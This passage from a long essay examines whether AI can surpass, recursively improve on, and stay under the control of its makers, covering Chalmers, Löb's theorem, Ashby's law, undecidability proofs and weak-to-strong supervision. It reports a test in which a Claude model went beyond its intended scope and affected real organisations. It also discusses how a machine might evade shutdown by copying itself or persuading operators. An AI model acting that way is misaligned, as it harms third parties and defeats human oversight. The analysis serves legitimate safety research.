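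The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets Claude against a different specialist on each project. An architect or an Anthropic engineer who tried all the projects would presumably do badly at the animation.

In forecasting, the best AI systems are about level with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. Many of the people who built the bots probably could not have done as well themselves, although a tie with professionals is not superhuman.

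Forecasting doesn't fit well with the idea that machines surpass people wherever there is an exact test, since events show who was right. One difference is that a forecast may take months to check, whereas AlphaGo Zero could finish millions of games in three days. Some events may also be so unpredictable that nobody could forecast them much better than the professionals do.

### Which creator?

Whether these systems have gone beyond their makers depends on who counts as the maker and how wide a range of abilities one compares.

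| "Nobody can make something better than…" | At one kind of task | At virtually all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| the person who programmed it | False since Samuel's program, if not earlier | Doubtful, but nobody has tested it directly |
| anyone at the company that made it | False, as AlphaGo Zero shows | Not refuted |
| the best human at each task | False, as AlphaGo Zero shows | Not refuted |
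| humanity as a whole | False for some problems in mathematics, on any ordinary reading | Not refuted |

The entry for humanity and mathematics needs the most defence. Claude learned from the writings of mathematicians, including Valiant, so in a broad sense they are all among its makers, and it could hardly have proved VP ≠ VNP without them. But none of them had found a proof in 47 years, alone or together, so Claude did something its makers had tried and failed to do.

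Mathematicians might have found a proof eventually, but speed is part of performance, and no evidence could ever refute a claim about what humanity might do with unlimited time. Saying that humanity proved the theorem by building Claude repeats the mistake in Yampolskiy's proof, where whatever a product can do counts as something its maker could already do.

The Riemann hypothesis is a weaker example, because Alpöge's guidance was part of the work. It shows that a mathematician and an AI system together can do what mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years, but not that the system could have done it alone.

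The argument against the basilisk depends on the right-hand column, because it is about superintelligence. No existing system is superintelligent, so the production claim has no counterexample there yet, but that is weak evidence that nobody can build one. Checkers had no counterexample in the 1960s either, when masters could still beat Samuel's program. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved the game by computer, and their program could no longer lose to anyone.

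## Can an intelligent system design a more intelligent successor, and can this repeat?

People may be able to create a superintelligence indirectly, by first building a system slightly better than they are at designing AI. That system may be able to build a better one still, and so on, as in the series of programs that Charles Stross imagined. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

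### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

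Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

In support of the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck.

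The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning has been extendible so far. Developers have repeatedly made language models more capable by improving the training and using more data and computing power. Improvement might still stop at the human level, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

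The third premise is Good's argument. It assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. If it holds, and people build a system that is more intelligent than they are by a certain ratio, that system can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, and the successor can do the same.

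### What happens if returns diminish

A simple model makes the assumption easier to test. Let human ability to design AI be 1, and suppose people can build a system that is 10% better at it. If xₙ is the ability of the nth system in the series, let the best successor it can build have ability

xₙ₊₁ = 1.1 × xₙᵖ.

When p = 1, a designer that is twice as able can build something twice as able, as the proportionality thesis requires. If p is higher, what it can build is more than twice as able, and if p is lower, less than twice as able.

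| p | Effect of doubling the designer's ability | What happens to the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Its best design is 2.14 times as able | Gains keep growing, and ability passes 100 after 19 generations |
| 1 | Its best design is twice as able | Each generation gains 10%, and ability passes 100 after 49 |
| 0.98 | Its best design is 1.97 times as able | Ability passes 100 after 168 generations and levels off near 117 |
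| 0.5 | Its best design is 1.41 times as able | Ability levels off at 1.21 |

With p = 0.5, successive gains are about 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. A system at the level where this series flattens can build its equal but nothing better. The claim that a creator cannot produce something more capable than itself would be true of that system, but false of people and of every earlier system in the series.

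Returns also diminish when p = 0.98, yet the series still passes a hundred times human ability. A critic therefore has to argue that returns diminish quickly, not just that they must diminish eventually. Chalmers similarly says that proportionality only has to last for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The model leaves out time, which Chalmers treats separately. Suppose the first design takes a year, and each later one takes less time in proportion to its designer's ability. With p = 1, the designs take 1, 1/1.1, 1/1.21 years and so on, and an infinite number of generations would take eleven years. Physical limits would break this pattern long before then. With p = 0.5, faster work only makes the series level off sooner.

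Nobody knows what p is. As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers says that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability differ.

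In reply to the second objection, Chalmers says the argument works for any ability that helps a system build others with more of that ability, and programming might be one. But other abilities have to improve along with it. A series of ever better programmers would not produce a superintelligence if the last of them were no better than people at medicine or diplomacy.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect low returns. One is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes the general problem that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will fail for another, such as the logarithm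 of the first.

Thorstad's evidence about research is stronger. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put in far more people and money as its research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. AI researchers would also have to work on the harder problems that remain.

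The chip industry also shows that progress can continue if effort grows fast enough. AI systems might supply the extra effort, since copying a program is much quicker than educating a scientist. The value of p depends on whether researchers improve faster than their problems get harder, and past growth is a poor guide to that. As Thorstad notes, a 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

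### Does it take a civilisation?

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because individual minds do not design intelligence. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that a single human clearly cannot design intelligence in one lifetime, or one of the billions who have lived would have done it already. A commenter replied that the same reasoning would imply that nobody could ever solve an unsolved problem, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

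Chollet's other argument is better. He thought that civilisation might eventually build a superhuman AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people, but that this AI could not develop a greater one by itself, "no more than any of us can". This exposes a gap in Good's argument, because a machine that surpasses every individual may still be less capable than all its makers together.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He says Chollet's argument needs a premise something like "when civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone". He gives AlphaGo Zero's mastery of go as a counterexample and says Chollet has to explain why designing AI is different.

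Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and chose their moves together online. People combine their abilities badly, partly because speech is slow, so a machine may not need the computing power of a thousand brains to outdo a thousand people.

Tests take longer in AI design than in go. However clever the designer is, finding out whether a large system works requires training it, which takes chips, electricity and time. Yudkowsky allows for this, guessing that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster.

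Chollet adds that civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for a long time, and that progress has been roughly linear. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. He mostly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent. Thorstad's figures suggest another explanation, that the problems have become harder, and a unified agent would face those harder problems too.

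The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion like Chollet's in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. De Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes* that Chiang thought human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, but individuals do not. Chiang asked why anyone should expect a person with an IQ of 300 to know how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350. The blogger cowtrix replies in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* that a step from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps would reach 350. But this works only if the later steps don't become too hard, so it assumes something close to the proportionality thesis.

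Compilers, which Chiang also discussed, are a good example of self-improvement that stops. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run. One that makes programs faster can translate its own code and so become faster itself. But the faster version produces the same translations as before, so repeating the process gains nothing.

Chiang also doubted that an AI has "intelligence knobs" that someone could turn without understanding how it works. The evidence favours cowtrix's reply that computing power is such a knob. Developers have made their language models far more capable, partly by training larger ones, even though they still don't understand in detail how the models work.

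The idea that a machine could improve itself without limit, which Chollet and Chiang reject, was earlier called the "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out three arguments for calling it a fallacy. The first is that researchers had spent half a century building programs that learned for a while and then stopped improving. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. The second is that chimpanzees learn too, but no chimpanzee will ever build even a chimp-level AI. The third is that any system that learns quickly must favour some kinds of answer over others, which limits what it can learn.

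Hall nevertheless rejects this position. He thinks it generalises from brains and programs that were below the necessary level, and that science has no obvious upper limit. An individual scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but a community can try many different ones. Hall argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a scientific community of such machines.

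The best reply to Chollet and Chiang accepts that communities do the designing, but holds that a community can consist of copies of an AI system. A company with enough computers can run thousands of copies and give them the papers and tools that its engineers use. This also fills the gap in Good's argument, because a thousand copies of a system better than any engineer should make a better team than a thousand engineers, if they work together at least as well. Chollet and Chiang still have a good case that hardware and experiments will limit the pace, but not that the community must consist of people.

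Hall expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, so he thought self-improvement would begin slowly. But AI systems turned out to be especially good at programming.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

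Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, but comparing Claude with the person is fair because both started from the same code.

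Another experiment gave Claude more freedom to study how a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

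People are still better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

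The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, and that METR put Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure.

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking advanced but does not claim that Claude can build its own successor. Anthropic has also found that when one part of the work speeds up, another part limits the overall pace. For example, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole process becomes at most 20 times faster. That would still be a huge change, and the limit disappears if AI takes over the last 5%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its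 successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch, a test any ordinary user could try. The system did so without further help, then improved the model when he asked. The new model was much less capable than the system that built it, as expected with so little computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but not that it can find the ideas needed to build one better than itself.

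Conitzer also found, in a working group in October 2026, that people mean different things by recursive self-improvement. It has already begun if the term includes AI helping people build better AI, but none of this evidence shows that it has begun without people taking part. People at Anthropic currently design each new Claude with help from the previous one, and the AI's share of the work is growing.

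### The Löbian obstacle

A system that could design a better successor might have no proof that it should trust that successor. Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. A considers building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule. Like Deep Blue's programmers, A cannot predict everything its creation will do, so it has to trust B's reasoning in general.

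A knows that B will do only what T proves to be safe. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also needs the principle that any action T proves safe is safe. But A reasons in T, and by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T cannot prove this principle.

Write □C for "T proves C". Löb's theorem applies to any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

If T proves □C → C, then T proves C.

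T can prove "if C is provable in T, then C is true" only when T can prove C. If T could prove this implication for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, as *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains in outline:

1. Assume that T proves □C → C. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves Ψ, then C".
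2. If T proves Ψ, it also proves "if T proves Ψ, then C". It can check its own proof of Ψ as well, so it proves that T proves Ψ. From these two results it proves C. All this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves □Ψ → □C.
3. Combining this with the assumption □C → C, T proves □Ψ → C.
4. This is equivalent to Ψ, so T has now proved Ψ.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □Ψ. By step 3, it then proves C.

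Now let C be the statement that some action of B's is safe. Unless A can already prove C, it cannot prove that B's proof of C would be reliable. A therefore cannot approve B in general, even though B has the same standards as A. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it as an inability to form trust by proof. Agents "tile" if they keep creating similar or better versions of themselves. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), an agent that wants to rewrite its own code has the same problem, because it cannot affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

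A can get around the obstacle by reasoning in a stronger theory that includes the principle that T is sound. It can then trust B, which uses T. But B can trust only a successor that uses something weaker than T, so each generation has to reason in a weaker theory than its maker. Two other options are to let B suggest proofs but not act, so that A can check each one, and to let an agent rewrite only certain parts of its code. Both give up some of the advantage of having a better successor.

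Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle and proposes two that avoid it.

The obstacle also does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this by proving that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, to maximise expected utility, never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the results depend only on how it behaves. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance doesn't have to trust a reasoner it cannot predict. Their second theorem covers agents that make one decision at a time, but it assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, which is much of what a proof of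 trust should establish.

Löb's theorem limits what A can prove about B, but it doesn't stop A from building B, or B from being both safe and more capable. People cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound either, and they build AI systems by training and testing them, without waiting for a proof. The obstacle is at most what Chalmers calls a defeater, because a system that insisted on proof might decline to build a successor it was able to build.

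Chalmers thought that decisions of this kind, by people or machines, were more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion than any limit on intelligence was. Conitzer models the decision as a simple game between two companies or countries. A side that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each such process does expected damage of r to both sides.

Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. If r is below 1, both will start, and each ends up with 1 − 2r. If r is between 1/2 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have been better off if neither had started. If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

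The result changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because AI of this kind either always ends in disaster or never does. A player who expects the other to start then faces the same danger either way, and might as well start too and take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because they expect the other to. With r above 1, both starting and neither starting are stable, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

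## Can a creator predict and control something more capable than itself?

Someone deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement would want to know what the resulting system will do and whether people could stop it. The claims that a creator cannot predict or control a more capable system are most plausible when they concern every detail of its behaviour, but people may be able to predict and control the things they care about without knowing every detail.

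### Moves and outcomes

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into the problem of prediction when trying to write stories. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he describes extrapolating technology straightforwardly until it led to minds greater than ours, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The more exact principle named after him is that anyone who could predict every move of a better player, such as Deep Blue, could play just as well by making those moves.

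A reader of Arbital correctly objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its whole calculation on paper. But doing this for the 20 billion moves its team mentioned would take more than 600 years at one move a second. The principle is therefore about what people can predict in the time they have. Programmers with a second copy of a machine can run it in advance, but then they are relying on the machine's own calculation, and they learn only what it does in the situations they try.

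The principle is also consistent with people predicting some of the moves. A beginner can see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. But a beginner who could predict nineteen moves out of twenty might still lose because of the twentieth. Similarly, the makers of a very capable system might predict most of what it does and be wrong about the acts that matter most.

Outcomes are often easier to predict than moves. As people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become more confident that it will win but less sure of its next move. This forecast depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. A spectator who didn't know that a grandmaster was letting a child win would predict the wrong result.

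Knowing what the system can do also helps people predict it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence with access to the internet and factories would have far more options. If people knew that it aimed at human welfare, they could expect welfare to improve, at least as the system measures it. They still might not know whether it would punish anyone along the way, which affects whether it could blackmail them.

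Someone who designs a more capable successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will see, think or do. But the designer may be able to prove something that holds in every case. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every list in order, including lists nobody has written yet.

### Requisite variety

Ashby gave the best-known theoretical limit on control, the law of requisite variety, in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. Suppose four disturbances can affect a system, and a controller sees which one has occurred before it responds. The letters in this table are the outcomes.

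| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | e |
| 2 | b | d | e |
| 3 | c | a | e |
| 4 | d | b | e |

Leaving aside the last column for now, all four outcomes can occur if the controller always chooses X. If it chooses X for disturbances 1 and 2, and Y for 3 and 4, only a and b can occur. The controller can't guarantee a single outcome, because no outcome appears more than once in either column.

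If a controller has R responses to D possible disturbances, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, at least D/R outcomes remain possible. This is because the controller must use some response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and those all lead to different outcomes. In Ashby's logarithmic version, each bit of variety in the responses can remove at most one bit of variety from the outcomes.

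To apply the law to AI, we can treat the machine's acts as disturbances and its supervisor's interventions as responses. Suppose the machine can do a million different things and, under any given intervention, each leads to a different outcome. A supervisor with ten interventions then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100,000. The supervisor therefore can't fully determine what happens, which supports the control claim.

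But the law allows a simple controller when the goal is coarse. If a and b are both acceptable, the controller with two responses is good enough. If the goal is only to avoid c and d, switching the system off always works, because it leads to e whatever the disturbance. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room within a comfortable range just by turning the heating on and off, although many things affect the temperature.

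Variety is also different from ability. A random number generator has enormous variety but is easy to control, since anyone can unplug it. A capable machine, however, might change the table. If it could copy itself to another computer or persuade its operator to leave it running, switching it off would no longer reliably lead to outcome e. Ashby's law doesn't imply that a machine will do this, but it doesn't rule it out.

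The supervisor also has to know when to act. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped his machine at any time, but didn't realise he should.

### The undecidability argument

The theory of computation provides another argument for the control claim. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that nobody can write a program that reliably tells whether a superintelligence will harm people. Their proof uses the halting problem:

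1. Suppose a program called Harm can correctly answer, for any program and any input, whether running them will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Harm could therefore tell whether any program will stop. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

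Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a more direct version. Suppose someone claims to have a verifier that can tell whether any AI model will always behave acceptably. An opponent builds a model that contains the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model misbehaves. If the verifier rejects it, the model behaves well. The verifier is wrong either way. (The model can obtain its own code by a trick like the one von Neumann used for machines that copy themselves.)

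Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because being superintelligent is a property of what a program does.

The mathematics is correct, but it has little to do with superintelligence. The harmful program in step 2 needn't be intelligent. The same theorem applies to the apps on a phone, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They answer that this confidence may not extend to a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would be a superintelligence's abilities, and the proof doesn't depend on those.

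Their definition of containment is also demanding, because a controller has to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Suppose a controller blocks any program that it can't prove safe within an hour. As long as its rules of proof are sound and describe harm correctly, it will never allow a harmful program. It will block many harmless ones, and perhaps all the useful ones, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

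Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", small Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general method can identify them. When the paper came out, researchers still couldn't tell whether about 40 of the machines with five working states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People worked out what each of these machines does without a general method.

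### Programs built to be provable

The usual reply to the undecidability argument is that a result about all programs doesn't rule out proving something about one program, especially if its makers designed it with the proof in mind. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which casts doubt on whether people could contain a powerful AI, notes that the proof is "only for arbitrary programs".

Melo and colleagues make this reply in detail. They suggest starting with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If its makers add a final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, they can prove that the output is always between 0 and 1, without understanding the rest of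 the model.

Melo and colleagues use a filter to extend this to alignment. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output known to be acceptable. This works for any model that always finishes its calculation. However, running a language model repeatedly, as an agent, can break the guarantee, because the judge approves outputs one at a time and the agent may never stop. They would therefore build in a limit on the number of steps.

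They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. If an output is itself a program, the judge would have to solve the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues proved unsolvable in general. The judge could reject every program that comes without a proof of safety, but somebody would still have to define safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject this whole approach because, they say, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. People can prove things about many programs written in general languages, including the exhaustive search that plays perfect chess, so the language is not a serious obstacle. The input is a bigger problem because nobody has a mathematical description of everything that counts as harming people, but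 that difficulty is unrelated to the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a proof about a system today may not apply once the system has modified itself. He accepts that people can sometimes verify one fixed system, though it may take too long to be practical. But he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, now to the property of staying safe. He argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because any supervisor good enough for the job would need a supervisor too.

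This result, too, rules out only a method that works for every possible system and every possible change. Suppose the program that recognises cats can rewrite everything except its final step. Its output will stay between 0 and 1 however often it rewrites the rest. Gumbau Mezquita would say that the program is less general because one part can't change. That is true, but the loss may be small, since the program can still get better at recognising cats.

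A proof also assumes that the computer runs the program as written. The slides for *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* summarise an exchange between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Shane Legg. Legg objected that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve physically, and Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove what it intends. The slides add that intentions must be physically implemented too. A system that could tamper with its own hardware might get around a final step that its program cannot rewrite.

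### When checking is easier than producing

The best reason for hope is that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. As Sutherland reported, one program checked all of Alpöge and Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than half an hour, although the proof is far too long for anyone to read. The checker compares each step with fixed rules, so it doesn't matter how clever the author is or whether the author is trying to deceive anyone. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker and the axioms, and check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

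In principle, the same method works for software. People could ask an AI system for a program together with a proof that it meets their specification. They would not need to understand the program, but they would need to get the specification right. Specifying that a program should put a list in order is easy, but nobody knows how to specify that it should do nothing its users would object to.

Without a specification, checking a piece of work may be no easier than producing it. To confirm that a chess move is best, a person has to search through the alternatives. Hiding a fault in a long program can be easier than finding it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People wouldn't be able to reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, or whether the system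 was answering their questions about it honestly.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

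Where people can't check a system's work, they might still be able to train it well. Companies usually train a language model partly on human ratings of its answers, and the raters will make more mistakes as the model moves beyond them. Burns and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 by having a weak AI model stand in for the people. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
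2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the well-trained large one the weak labels had closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that reproduced all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

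| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think the students already had most of the relevant knowledge, so the weak labels only had to show them which task to do. This fits their finding that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

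The results improved when the researchers rewarded the student during training for trusting its own confident answers. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, it worked better to have the weak model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on. People hope to keep a series of ever better AI systems aligned in a similar way, by having each one help to supervise the next. But training in steps helped only slightly with the language tasks, and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

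The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because companies use predictions of human preferences to train their models to behave well. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work badly for superhuman models.

The experiment may also have been too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of these tasks done well, but a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A superhuman model would also probably understand people very well, so it might learn to give the answers its raters would give, including the wrong ones, more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a small model.

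Later work has tried to explain the gain. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the student's advantage over its supervisor roughly equals how much they disagree. This would be useful, because people can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers. But it can't be true of every student, since one that has learned the wrong lesson will also disagree with its supervisor.

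*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same measure, as did Anthropic's experiment with a team of Claude agents. That experiment closed nearly all of the gap, though not reliably for full-sized models. It also raises the new question of how far people should rely on AI systems to find methods for supervising AI systems.

### Shaping goals and overriding acts

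People can control a machine by shaping its goals or overriding its actions. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a similar distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His "motivation selection" includes programming ethical principles into a system and teaching it to stay within limits. His "capability control" includes isolating a system, running it on poor hardware and setting triggers that shut it down automatically.

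Overriding a machine gets harder as it becomes more capable, because someone has to notice the problem in time and the machine must be unable to stop them. Shaping the machine doesn't require people to outwit it, since they do it while building and training it. A more capable machine will be better at achieving what they wanted if the shaping succeeds, or something else if it fails. If it fails, they may need to override the machine when its capability has made that hardest.

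Roko's remedy for the basilisk was to shape the AI's goals so that it would not make threats. This is a coarse aim, like keeping the outcome to a or b in Ashby's table. The designers would only have to make sure the AI doesn't punish people for having failed to help, without deciding everything else it does. So the control claim could be true and the designers could still rule out the basilisk. Whether they would succeed depends on how reliably training works.

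Developers can control current AI models fairly well, but not reliably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a LessWrong post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. In a 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

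That August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely, partly because the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

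In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating more than with its reasons. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

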